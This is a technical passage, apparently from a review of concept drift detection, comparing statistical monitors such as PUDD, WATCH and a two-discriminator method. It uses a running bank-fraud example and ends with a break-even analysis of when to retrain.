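A longer window makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. If the alarm threshold for a single feature is D = 0.061, an unchanged feature exceeds it 5% of the time with 1,000 payments per window, but only about 0.1% of the time with 2,000. The longer window takes twice as long to fill, though, and until then it mixes payments from before and after the change, which makes the difference look smaller. Frequent testing also leads to more false alarms. A test at the 5% level, run every day, produces about 18 a year when nothing has changed.

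The result also depends on where the operator divides the stream. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) give the example of a variable whose average climbs steadily from 0 to 10. If the detector splits this stretch in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by only 5. They argue that an alarm shows a difference between two chosen windows, and that in real streams it is usually impossible to verify whether this difference matches a real change in the process behind the data.

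A reference window that moves with the stream can miss slow drift. If the shop receives 1,000 payments a week, its prices rise by about €2.50 from one week to the next, and the resulting gap of 0.025 is far below either threshold. Comparing each week with the original data would reveal the drift within a month, but a fixed reference also keeps triggering alarms long after a harmless change has become normal.

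### Watching the model's confidence

Most classifiers produce a probability with each answer. A detector that monitors these probabilities needs no labels and is unaffected by input changes that don't alter them. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) introduced the detector MD3, which tracks the share of inputs that fall in the region where the classifier is uncertain. If that share rises from 3% to 9%, more inputs lie near the learned boundary, where mistakes are usually more common. In tests on ten datasets, MD3 raised significantly fewer false alarms than detectors that monitored the features.

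Other detectors monitor a neural network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes from each input before choosing a class. *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024) describes DriftLens, which fits one bell-shaped distribution to the embeddings of all inputs and another to those of each predicted class. It then compares these distributions with the ones from the training data. Comparing each class separately can show which predicted class the drift affects most. DriftLens outperformed earlier detectors in 15 of 17 test cases.

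Monitoring confidence fails if the classifier is confidently wrong. In the XOR example, the straight line classified every point in the left half of the square correctly and every point in the right half incorrectly. But a point on the right is as far from the line as its mirror image on the left, so the classifier is equally confident about both, and the distribution of confidence stays the same when the stream moves from the left half to the right. *FMMO* (2026) describes the same limitation in methods that estimate performance from confidence scores.

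### Detecting drift while the error is stable

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, argue that predicted probabilities can change before any answer does. Suppose the bank's classifier used to give a type of genuine payment a 95% chance of being genuine, and now gives it 60%. It still answers correctly, so the error rate hasn't moved, but the classifier is closer to making a mistake. Their index captures this as

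u = 1 − (the probability the classifier gave to the true class),

which rises from 0.05 to 0.40 for these payments. Their detector, PUDD, tries every possible way of cutting the recent stream in two. At each cut it sorts the correct predictions into bins by their value of u, puts all the mistakes in one further bin, and uses a chi-square test to compare the counts before and after the cut. It raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is below a threshold, without correcting for the number of cuts.

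Lu and colleagues prove that any change in the error rate across a cut also changes the bins' shares, while the shares can change without affecting the error rate. The index can therefore reflect changes that the error rate misses, but this doesn't guarantee an earlier alarm from a limited sample. If only the error rate changes, the extra bins add noise. At the 5% level, the chi-square statistic must exceed 11.1 with six bins to signal a change, compared with 3.8 with two.

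The index also needs the true label, so at a bank whose labels take 30 days, PUDD would have to wait for them, as an error monitor would. Gower-Winter and colleagues nevertheless list PUDD among attempts to work around the need for labelled data.

The experiments compared PUDD with seven older detectors by the accuracy of classifiers that retrained after each alarm. When the classifiers also learned continuously, PUDD came first in 17 of 24 combinations of dataset and classifier. With one classifier on electricity prices, accuracy was 74.9%, against 72.3% for the best older detector. Accuracy doesn't measure how early the alarms came, and Gower-Winter and colleagues warn that a detector can look good just because frequent alarms cause frequent retraining. Frequent retraining may not fully explain PUDD's results, since PUDD did best most often at its strictest threshold.

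### How much warning operators get

*Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) defines the lead as the time between a warning signal and the model's failure. Its tests on graph data include a sudden failure and a harmless change as controls, to distinguish a detector that gives true early warning from one that is merely fast or reacts to anything new. Evidence from deployed systems rarely meets this standard.

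*Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning* (Bruin, 2025), a student thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether drift scores give early warning of a fall in a model's AUC. Bruin's account of the set-up shows a simulation, although the thesis describes eight years of data from a deployed recommendation system. A model was trained on early Amazon fashion reviews from a public dataset, then processed the later reviews in date order. Scores based on the distance between new and old embeddings passed a warning threshold of 0.25 an average of 87 days before the AUC began to fall. Scores that compared whole distributions of embeddings passed it 34 days after the fall had begun.

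The thesis doesn't report how many falls these averages cover, and it describes only one long decline in the eight years, with AUC staying at about 0.99 until early 2021 and dropping to 0.58 by mid-2022. It also doesn't count the alarms that weren't followed by a fall, though Bruin acknowledges that the distance scores produce more false positives. The lead depends on the threshold too. The scores passed 0.25 in late 2020 and 0.40 by April 2021, shortly before the decline, so a higher threshold would have given much less warning. The reported t-statistic of 4.3 doesn't match the published averages and their ranges, which imply at least 6.3. The 87-day lead is therefore suggestive, but it rests on one case, which is too little evidence for an operator to plan around.

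Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. They compared a classifier's AUC for 14 findings with an MMD test on a combination of image features and the classifier's outputs. When COVID-19 arrived, the AUC barely changed, but the MMD test detected the first wave and its end, both with a delay. Because there was no measured loss of performance, the study can't show whether the test would detect drift before such a loss. The stable AUC also doesn't show that the classifier handled COVID-19 well, because the disease wasn't one of the 14 findings.

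The test's sensitivity varied widely between patient groups. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in those over 65 only when it reached 30%. With 500 images, it never detected a higher share of men, even after an increase of 50%. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 images.

Kore and colleagues also describe a case where monitoring the inputs is useful even when labels arrive promptly. Suppose a hospital checks its classifier each month on 90 men and 10 women, and the error is 8% for men and 20% for women, so the measured error is 9.2%. If women become 90% of the patients but the hospital keeps its old sample, the measured error stays at 9.2% while the true error is 18.8%. Monitoring the inputs would show that the sample no longer represents the patients.

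### Significant but harmless changes

The main objection to input-based detectors is that with enough data they detect changes too small to matter. In the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the gap between the two cumulative distributions needed for significance is inversely proportional to the square root of the window length. With a million inputs per window, a gap of 0.002 is enough. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in sales forecasts for up to 270 million combinations of product and location. All the tests found highly significant drift, but the forecasts remained as accurate as before.

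More data can't stop an input monitor from flagging harmless changes, because the inputs really have changed. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested monitors on models that estimate the state of a radio channel. An input monitor flagged 43% of windows under one harmless change but only 13% under a change that severely degraded the estimates. Averaging over five windows raised the monitor's alarm rate for harmless changes to 53%.

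One remedy is to set a threshold on the size of a change as well as on its significance. Eck and colleagues computed the Bhattacharyya coefficient, ∫ √(p(x)q(x)) dx, where p and q are the old and new densities. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap, and unlike a p-value it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. It is 0.9 when the shop's prices have moved by €10. *USAD* (2026), which concerns deliberate attacks on image classifiers, proposes testing whether a change exceeds an acceptable range. A size threshold works well if harmful changes are much larger than harmless ones, as they were in that paper's experiments, but the bank's largest drift was the one that did no harm.

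Another remedy is to monitor only what the model uses. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representation of two X-ray classifiers in directions that their final layer ignores, so no output changed. A monitor on the representation raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor on the outputs raised none. When they altered the images, for example by blurring them, the alarm rates were 97% for the representation monitor and 52% for the output monitor. The average shift in the predicted probabilities best predicted how much less accurate those probabilities would become. The representation better predicted the loss of AUC, so the right signal depends on which kind of performance the operator cares about.

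Testing only a few important features can miss a change that makes predictions worse. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), tests on the three features that mattered most to the model found no change, even though the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%.

An operator can also require two signals before raising an alarm. *When to Trust a PFN* combines a test for a shift in the inputs with a test for a drop in the model's confidence. Requiring both increased the share of the paper's harmless shifts that raised no alarm from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. The second condition can only remove alarms, so it can't detect a harmful shift that the first test misses.

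The most direct remedy is to weight each change in the inputs by the classifier's error rate where the change occurs, as in the earlier formula for a fixed classifier. The bank can then ignore the move from group A to group B. It can also calculate, before any new label arrives, that group C's growth to 3% should raise the overall error rate by 0.56 points. This estimate is rough because 10,000 old payments include only 100 from group C. The group's 30% error rate is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so the expected rise is between 0.38 and 0.74 points.

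When there are no predefined groups, a second model can learn to predict where the first one errs. Badea and colleagues tried this, but their error models explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images, too little for a fair test of the approach. Both versions rely on old labels, so neither gives a dependable estimate for kinds of input missing from the old data. Both also assume that P(y|x) hasn't changed, which comparing inputs can't confirm.

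## Finding out whether the boundary has moved

An alarm rarely shows which kind of drift caused it. To find out whether the correct answers have changed, an operator has to compare the labels of similar inputs from before and after the drift.

Two detectors meant to identify real drift may also flag virtual drift. *A Probabilistic Approach for Detecting Real Concept Drift* (Parasteh and Sadaoui) describes a detector that signals real drift when confident mistakes make up more than 47% of the last 20 examples. This rule assumes that P(x) hasn't changed. In the XOR example, the straight line is often confident and wrong, so the detector would probably report real drift although the drift is virtual. *Partially Supervised Classification for Early Concept Drift Detection* (Fuccellaro, Simon and Zemmari) describes a method that separates real from virtual drift without new labels. But the paper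 defines any drift that lowers accuracy as real, which would include the XOR drift.

### Comparing labels for similar inputs

Suppose the bank finds that its overall fraud rate has risen from 1.4% to 2.6%. In the earlier example, this rise could come either from customers travelling more or from criminals targeting foreign payments. The bank can distinguish the two cases by the fraud rate among foreign payments, which stays at 5% in the first and rises to 17% in the second. By the formula used earlier for error rates, it needs about 100 labelled foreign payments from each period to detect that rise. It already has the old ones, but if it drew the new ones at random from all its payments, it would have to label about 1,000 to get 100 foreign ones.

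The bank can also avoid most of the 30-day wait by asking its investigators to check 100 recent foreign payments with the cardholders. It has to pick these at random, because the suspicious payments that investigators normally check have a high fraud rate even when nothing has changed.

The comparison can still mislead if the group is too broad. Suppose half of the foreign payments are made in shops, with a fraud rate of 2%, and half online, with a rate of 8%. If the online share grows to 90%, the fraud rate for foreign payments rises from 5% to 7.4%, although neither type has become riskier. Splitting the group would show that the drift is virtual, but each split leaves fewer labels per group.

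Labels from the changed region also show whether the true boundary has moved. Real drift can occur without moving it, as in the rise from 5% to 17%.

An operator who doesn't know where the boundary may have moved has to use some of the labels to search for the change. Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, propose a method for models that predict a number, such as an electricity price. At each step, the method uses part of a fixed labelling budget close to inputs where the model made large errors, choosing each of these inputs with a probability proportional to its squared error. It uses the rest in regions it hasn't checked for a long time. It raises an alarm when a running average of the largest errors, or of their spread, crosses a limit.

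But a large error shows only that the model is wrong in that region. It may always have been wrong there, as the bank's classifier was in group C. To diagnose real drift, the operator still has to compare the new labels with old ones from the same region.

Comparing the inputs within each class doesn't reliably show whether the boundary has moved, because virtual drift usually changes those inputs too, as it did when the bank's customers travelled more. The comparison does help to distinguish real drift from a change in the proportions of the classes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* suggests it as one workaround, because standard two-sample tests can't directly test conditional distributions.

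### Two classifiers that guess the window

Oda developed a monitor that compares labels for similar inputs without predefined groups. It takes equal numbers of examples from an old window and a recent one, and Z records which window each example came from. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It obeys the rule

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X).

The input term, I(Z; X), is the information an input gives about which window it came from. The label term, I(Z; Y|X), is the additional information the label gives once the input is known. If P(y|x) hasn't changed, the label term is zero, however far the inputs have moved. The label term therefore quantifies real drift as defined earlier through conditional independence.

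The two terms add up to at most ln 2, or about 0.69, which would mean that every example gives away its window. For the bank's three drifts, they are:

| | Input term | Label term |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual drift: foreign payments grow from 10% to 40% | 0.063 | 0 |
| Real drift: fraud among them rises from 5% to 17% | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Mixed drift: both | 0.063 | 0.0028 |

The monitor estimates the terms as follows:

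1. It trains one classifier to predict the window from the input alone, and another to predict it from the input and the label.
2. On examples that it held back from training, it computes each classifier's log loss, the average of −ln(the probability given to the correct window). Pure guessing gives ln 2.
3. The input term is ln 2 minus the log loss of the inputs-only classifier.
4. The label term is the log loss of the inputs-only classifier minus that of the classifier that also sees the label.

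In the bank's real drift, the inputs-only classifier can do no better than chance at telling recent payments from older ones. The classifier that also sees the labels can learn that a fraudulent foreign payment has a 77% chance of being recent, because 17 out of every 22 such payments are recent.

In practice, both classifiers have a log loss above the lowest possible value. If the excess is ε₁ for the inputs-only classifier and ε₂ for the other, the estimated label term is off by ε₁ − ε₂. Apart from sampling noise, then, only a poor inputs-only classifier can create a false sign of real drift. Oda's companion paper, *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, constructs such a case. The inputs became more spread out, which a linear classifier couldn't learn, and the label happened to carry the missing information. The estimated label term was 0.024, although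 the true value was zero. More flexible classifiers brought the estimate down to −0.003.

That false signal is 12 times as large as the label term for the bank's real drift. The bank's label term is small because most payments are domestic and fraud is rare even among foreign ones. With perfect classifiers, about 1,000 labelled payments per window would be enough to detect the drift, but a tiny imperfection in the classifiers could hide or imitate it.

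Oda's monitor reports one of three results. It reports real drift if the label term is large enough and statistically significant, even if the inputs have changed too, so mixed drift counts as real. It reports virtual drift if only the input term passes its threshold. It reports that the windows are "incomparable" if the input term exceeds 90% of ln 2. The windows then overlap so little that the label term can be at most 0.07, and a value near zero doesn't show that P(y|x) is unchanged. In that case, Oda advises collecting data or resetting the old window.

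### How the monitor did in tests

Oda tested the monitor on four families of artificial stream. Two of them, SEA and STAGGER, contain real drift, in which the rule that decides the class changes. The third has pure virtual drift, and the fourth doesn't change. Each stream had 20,000 examples, with any change at example 10,000, and Oda ran each family with 10 random seeds.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Correct type | Delay, in examples |
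|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.18 | 0.60 (SEA) | 0.5 | 56–5,320 |
| Drift Detection Method | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 21–660 |
| Early Drift Detection Method | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 90–690 |
| D3 (inputs only) | 0.00 | 1.00 (real drift) | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| WATCH (Oda's version) | 0.20 | 0.60 (SEA) | 1.0 | 34–5,506 |
| Oda's monitor | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 500–1,650 |

The older detectors don't identify the type of drift. Oda counted every alarm from an error-based detector as a claim of real drift and every alarm from D3 as a claim of virtual drift, so their scores for type largely reflect that choice. The monitor's result is strong, with no false alarms in 40 runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The benchmark also didn't test the "incomparable" verdict, because no stream came near its threshold, and moving the threshold to 80%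 or 95% of ln 2 changed no verdicts.

On INSECTS, a real stream with five documented changes linked to temperature, the monitor identified every change as mixed, with input terms between 0.26 and 0.31 and label terms between 0.13 and 0.24. When an earlier temperature returned, the label term between the matching periods was at most 0.03, which showed that an old concept had come back. The label terms for the five changes are at least 65 times as large as the one for the bank's real drift, so success on INSECTS is weak evidence that the monitor would detect drifts in rare classes.

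Oda also delayed the labels. The monitor detected a real drift after 1,300 examples with immediate labels, after 2,300 with a delay of 1,000 examples, and after 3,300 with a delay of 2,000. The delays didn't slow the detection of virtual drift, because the input term needs no labels. In a mixed drift at the bank, however, the input term would rise a month before the label term could, and during that month the monitor would presumably report virtual drift. The four stream families contained no mixed drift, so the test couldn't reveal this problem. An early report of virtual drift is therefore provisional, and quickly labelling 100 foreign payments would be a good way to check it.

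A monitor that tests after every block of data also has many chances to be wrong. Oda found that in borderline cases, repeated testing led to a definite decision in 63% of runs, split almost evenly between the two possible actions. Oda's alternative places imaginary bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the capital ever grows by a factor of c is at most 1/c, however often the monitor tests. This version raised no false alarms and took 20% longer to detect a drift. But losses from a long stable period can outweigh new evidence of a change, so *Evidence Before Expansion* (2026), another companion paper, runs several bets in parallel, each starting at a different time.

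### What the retraining experiment shows

Oda then measured whether knowing the type of drift is useful, by comparing policies for what to do after an alarm:

| Policy | Accuracy on SEA | Accuracy on STAGGER | Accuracy with virtual drift | Labels spent on virtual drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 86.7% | 60.4% | 89.4% | 0 |
| Retrain after every alarm | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.6% | 2,000 |
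| Retrain only after a verdict of real drift | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 0 |

On the virtual-drift stream, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Oda would keep the old model because it is "still pointwise correct", but that is true only where the learned boundary matches the true one. Since retraining helped so little, the stream apparently never moved many inputs to a region where the old model was weak and a new one could have done better. The error-based detectors did raise alarms on this stream, so the error rate probably changed at some point, but this may be because some inputs were harder for any model.

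The same policy could do much worse on another virtual drift. In the earlier example with the inputs 1, 2 and 3, one of two equally good rules became wrong a third of the time when x = 3 appeared. The input term for that drift is 0.13, far below the "incomparable" threshold, and the label term is zero because there are no old examples with x = 3 to compare with. The monitor would report virtual drift, and the policy would keep the classifier even though retraining could remove all its mistakes. Oda's experiment therefore supports skipping retraining when the model already handles the new inputs well, but a report of virtual drift doesn't establish that the model handles them well.

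### Adapting to mild changes in the inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) measures how badly each new label fits a deployed model's prediction. For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. WATCH converts each score into a p-value, the share of old examples with a higher score. If nothing has changed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. WATCH bets against this even spread, using a process called a conformal martingale, and raises an alarm when its capital has grown by a set factor.

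This basic version also raises alarms for harmless changes in the inputs. WATCH therefore runs a second betting process that uses only the inputs. When that process signals a change, WATCH trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and uses it to estimate the importance weight w(x). From then on, WATCH weights each old score by w(x). If P(y|x) is unchanged and the weights are right, the p-values are uniformly distributed again. An alarm then means that P(y|x) has changed or that the weights are wrong, for example because hardly any old inputs resemble the new ones.

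Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. WATCH can adapt if new patients are somewhat younger, because the earlier data include many young adults. It raises an alarm if new patients are much older than any in the earlier data. It also raises an alarm if a new microbe makes sepsis more common in children, which is real drift.

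WATCH diagnoses real drift when only the main process raises an alarm, and an extreme change in the inputs when the inputs-only process raises one too. A mixed drift would often set off both, so WATCH would tend to classify it as extreme virtual drift, while Oda's monitor would classify it as real.

In an experiment on medical spending records, Prinster and colleagues shifted the patient mix towards younger and better-educated people after the first 500 of 3,000 test examples. The unweighted version raised unnecessary alarms, while WATCH adapted and raised none on average over 200 runs. They also created real drift in three datasets by altering the labels. WATCH detected it after 116 to 190 examples on average, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks the model's loss directly. With a weaker guarantee against false alarms, the two methods were about equally fast on two of the three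 datasets. Labels arrived immediately in all these tests.

Whether a change counts as mild depends on the classifier that estimates the weights. In one simulation, WATCH raised an alarm when it used logistic regression but not when it used a neural network on the same data. A mild change can still lower accuracy, as when the bank's group C grows to 20% of payments. P(y|x) is the same and the old data include payments from C, so with accurate weights WATCH should adapt without raising an alarm. Its prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to include the true one about 90% of the time, would get wider, but the classifier's single best guesses would be wrong more than three times as often as before.

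The guarantee against false alarms also has conditions. For the algorithm that Prinster and colleagues actually run, it requires correct weights and an old sample large enough to represent the distribution of scores exactly. Earlier versions of the paper stated the theorem too broadly, and the current version corrects it.

In Oda's benchmark, WATCH was much faster than Oda's monitor when the drift was strong, detecting the change in STAGGER after 34 to 51 examples. But it missed three of five changes in SEA, and on two of five stable streams it raised false alarms at every threshold tried. These results are for Oda's re-implementation of WATCH, and the benchmark's scoring did not reward adapting to mild changes.

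### Why no detector finds every real drift

Neither monitor can work on every stream. Hinder and colleagues (2023) call a detector universal if, given enough data, it raises correct alarms with high probability whatever the stream's distributions. They show that universal detectors exist for drift in the inputs and for drift in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, but not for real drift.

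A test for a change in the inputs can shuffle the old and new inputs together, as the MMD test does, but a test for real drift would have to shuffle labels only among examples with the same input. If the inputs are continuous, such as exact amounts and times, no two examples have the same input. The test has to use similar inputs instead, and it can't rule out that the correct label varies sharply between them.

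Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every distribution with continuous inputs, it detects any given real drift at most 5% of the time, however large the sample.

Hinder and colleagues also show that detectors that look for changes in the best model or its error can miss real drift. For straight-line classifiers on a plane, any set of more than 16 points allows a real drift that changes neither the best line nor its error rate. The number of ways to label the points doubles with each added point, while the number of ways a line can divide them grows much more slowly. With enough points, two different labellings must therefore share the same best line and the same number of mistakes, and a stream can switch from one to the other. A purely virtual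 drift can also change which line is best, with as few as four points, as in the XOR pattern.

They advise finding candidate change points with a detector for the inputs or the joint distribution, and then testing P(y|x) at those points. In their experiments, an input-based detector called ShapeDD raised an average of 0.66 to 1.00 alarms at the real drift, depending on the dataset, and few where nothing had changed. But that real drift always came with virtual drift. To find candidate points for purely real drift, a detector would have to use the labels as well.

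The good results of Oda's monitor and WATCH are consistent with the proofs because both methods rely on assumptions that the proofs leave out. Oda's monitor needs overlapping windows and an inputs-only classifier that can learn how the inputs changed. WATCH needs accurate importance weights. Both need labels from after the change. The artificial streams in Oda's benchmark have simple rules, which makes such assumptions easier to meet than they would be at the bank.

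The bank's comparison of foreign and domestic payments avoids the impossibility result in another way. Shah and Peters note that their proof requires continuous inputs. With a few fixed groups, many payments share the same input, and the bank can test each group separately. It then has to assume that the mix of payments within each group hasn't changed in a way that affects fraud. The mix did change in that way when foreign payments moved from shops to the internet.

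## When acting before accuracy falls is worth the cost

Suppose the bank sees that group C is growing, but its error rate still looks normal. It can wait for the error monitor to raise an alarm, or it can act on the change in the inputs alone. The case for acting early, which we can call the delayed-cost argument, has four premises:

1. The change in the inputs will continue.
2. It leads to inputs that the classifier often gets wrong.
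3. Labels and retraining take time, so a bank that waits for the error to rise will go on making avoidable mistakes for weeks.
4. Those mistakes can't be undone.

### Who defends the premises

*DDG-DA* (2022), a method for adapting forecasting models, starts from the premise that drift often continues after a model has been updated, so a model fitted to the latest data may already be out of date when it is used. DDG-DA therefore tries to predict the next distribution of the data and trains the model for that. This works only when drift is partly predictable, as with the seasonal changes that *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) gives as an example. Seasonal drift also reverses, so a fix for December's payments may be of little use in February.

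Wang and colleagues come closest to supporting the second premise. They argue that virtual drift can make a well-learned boundary unsuitable, though not that it usually does. They also argue that methods for handling virtual drift can work without feedback on the classifier's performance.

On the third premise, Zhao and Shen (2024) point out in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* that nobody can score a forecast until the period it covers has passed. A model that learns from scored forecasts therefore adapts to conditions that may already be gone. Their method, Proceed, estimates how far the current input has moved from the latest training examples and adjusts the model immediately. On five real datasets, it improved forecasts more than the best existing online learning methods. This is good evidence that acting before the labels arrive can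 be worthwhile, although it comes from forecasting rather than classification.

Acting early also requires an early enough warning. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* measured how long before harm its monitor raised an alarm on artificial streams of graphs. Harm meant that the model's prediction sets contained the true class less than 90% of the time. In four kinds of gradual drift, the median warning came 8 to 14.5 steps ahead, in streams of 130 steps. In sudden drift, there was no warning. The delayed-cost argument therefore applies mainly to gradual drift. Even then, detection depends on the signal used. When the harm came from a change in the inputs that left the predictive patterns intact, the monitor's main signal raised no alarm in any of the 30 runs, and only a second signal detected the change.

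The fourth premise depends on the application. A bank can rarely recover a fraudulent payment once the money has gone, but it can still correct some mistakes if it holds large transfers for a day.

### The case for ignoring virtual drift

Fuccellaro, Simon and Zemmari (2023), in *A Robust Drift Detection Algorithm with High Accuracy*, design a detector to ignore virtual drift. They argue that false alarms cause unnecessary downtime and make people lose confidence in the detector.

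The RDD detector trains a decision tree on old labelled data and treats each leaf as a region. It drops leaves that contain too few examples or in which more than 20% of the labels disagree with the majority. In each remaining leaf, it compares how widely each feature varies in the old and new inputs. It raises an alarm if enough leaves have changed.

RDD would probably miss the growth of group C because it compares the spread of values within a leaf, not the number of inputs that land there. And if C formed a leaf in which 30% of the labels disagreed with the majority, RDD would drop that leaf. So it would miss the kind of virtual drift that the argument about delayed accuracy loss describes.

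The experiments by Fuccellaro and colleagues don't settle the dispute, because they define virtual drift as a change that doesn't affect the model. They tried to create it by disturbing the quarter of the features that mattered least to a random forest. They counted a drift as real if the forest's accuracy fell more between the undisturbed validation data and the disturbed data than between the training data and the validation data. Ignoring a change that has turned out to be harmless is right, but the bank can't know in week 1 whether accuracy will hold until week 10.

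Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Concept Drift Detection from Multi-Class Imbalanced Data Streams*, write that virtual drift "cannot be ignored" because it could trigger false alarms and force unnecessary updates that consume resources. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* recommends error-based detectors when the main interest is prediction, because inputs can change a lot with little effect on accuracy. Whether acting early is worthwhile despite these objections depends on how often a change in the inputs leads to a loss of accuracy, and on how much harm is done by updating needlessly or too late.

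### A break-even calculation

Suppose the bank now handles 10,000 payments a week and learns the correct labels of a random 1,000 of them by the end of the week. Group C made up 1% of payments before the drift and makes up (1 + k)% in week k, while group A shrinks by the same amount. By the formula used earlier, detecting the rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 payments per window, so the input test has enough data in week 1. An error test that compares each week's 1,000 labels with 1,000 old ones doesn't have enough data until week 9, when the error has risen from 2.28% to 4.80%.

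Each alarm leads to a fix that takes effect two weeks later and cuts the classifier's error on C from 30% to 5%. The early fix therefore works from week 3 and the late one from week 11. In the eight weeks between, C's share rises from 4% to 11%, so the early fix avoids

10,000 × (4% + 5% + … + 11%) × (30% − 5%) = 1,500 errors.

Let each error cost 5 units and each fix 1,000 units. If the drift continues, the bank has to pay for a fix sooner or later, so acting early saves the full 7,500 units. If the drift doesn't continue, suppose that the fix is useless and the bank has wasted 1,000 units. With p as the chance that the drift continues, the two sides balance when

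7,500p = 1,000(1 − p), which gives p = 1,000 / 8,500, or about 12%.

On these figures, early action is worth its cost even if the drift stops after seven out of eight alarms. It is also too pessimistic to treat the fix as useless when the drift stops. If C fell back to 1% of payments, the fix would still prevent 25 errors a week and recover its cost in eight weeks. The bank may benefit from repairing a known weakness even without drift.

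But a needless update can do harm beyond its price, for example if the new model is worse on groups A and B. If this harm costs H units, the balance becomes

7,500p = (1,000 + H)(1 − p), which gives p = (1,000 + H) / (8,500 + H).

If the new model misclassifies an extra 0.5% of all payments for eight weeks, it makes 400 more errors, so H = 2,000 and the threshold rises to 29%. At H = 6,500, the threshold is 50%. These figures assume that the update does harm only if the drift stops. If it does the same harm whether or not the drift stops, the threshold for H = 2,000 is 35%.

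Other assumptions matter just as much:

| Change to the example | Errors avoided by acting early | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 12% |
| Labels arrive four weeks later | 2,850 | 7% |
| The error test pools all labels since week 1 | 750 | 21% |
| The early fix only cuts C's error to 20% and needs repeating | 600 | 33% |
| Even the best classifier mislabels 25% of C | 300 | 40% |
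| A fix costs 10,000 units | 1,500 | 57% |

In the third row, the bank compares all its labels since the drift began with an equal number from before, which gives it enough data in week 6. It uses the input alarm to decide when to start pooling labels. So detecting a change in the inputs can speed up the error test even if the bank decides not to retrain in response.

### Estimating the coming error from old labels

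The bank can partly check the second premise in week 1, using labels it already has. If e_i is 1 when the classifier mislabelled old example i and 0 otherwise, and w(x_i) is that example's importance weight, then

estimated error = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) e_i.

Suppose the bank has 10,000 old labelled payments, with 120 mistakes in group A, 78 in B and 30 in C. It expects C to grow to 11% by week 10 and A to shrink from 60% to 50%. The weights are then 0.83 for A, 1 for B and 11 for C, and the estimate is

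(0.83 × 120 + 1 × 78 + 11 × 30) / 10,000 = 5.1%.

The weights come from the bank's forecast of the mix, not today's mix, so the estimate is only as accurate as that forecast. It's also uncertain by about one percentage point either way, because 30 old mistakes count 11 times each.

Without predefined groups, the bank can get the weights from a classifier that distinguishes new inputs from old ones, as Prinster and colleagues do. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input probability g of being new, that input's weight is g / (1 − g). These weights describe the current mix, so the bank still has to extrapolate them.

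*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes importance-weighted cross-validation, which applies the weights when comparing models on held-out data. The bank could use it to check whether a retrained model would beat the current one on the expected mix. The survey also describes raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1 to stabilize training when some weights are very large. This would be risky when estimating the coming error. With a power of 0.5, C's weight falls from 11 to 3.3 and the estimate from 5.1% to about 3%, which hides most of the loss.

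Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested such estimates on a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. They compared two simulated changes and a mixture of them:

| What changed | Error of the estimate with importance weights | Error when assuming no change |
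|---|---|---|
| Less active users became more common | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| A fault recorded half of all users as inactive | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The weights worked very well when the users themselves changed, but with the fault they were worse than doing nothing. Many users recorded as inactive were still active and unlikely to cancel, so the same recorded input now came with a different chance of cancelling. This is real drift by the definition used here, because P(y|x) has changed for the inputs the model receives. The estimate would also miss real drift in the world, such as fraudsters changing their methods in group B.

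Entirely new inputs cause another failure. If payments from a new app make up 20% of the stream and the old data contain none, the correct weights average only 0.8 over the old data. Rescaling them to average 1 in effect assumes that app payments have the same error rate as the rest of the stream. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the weights have an upper limit or are known exactly. The first assumption can fail where old examples are very rare, and an operator with real data can't know the exact weights.

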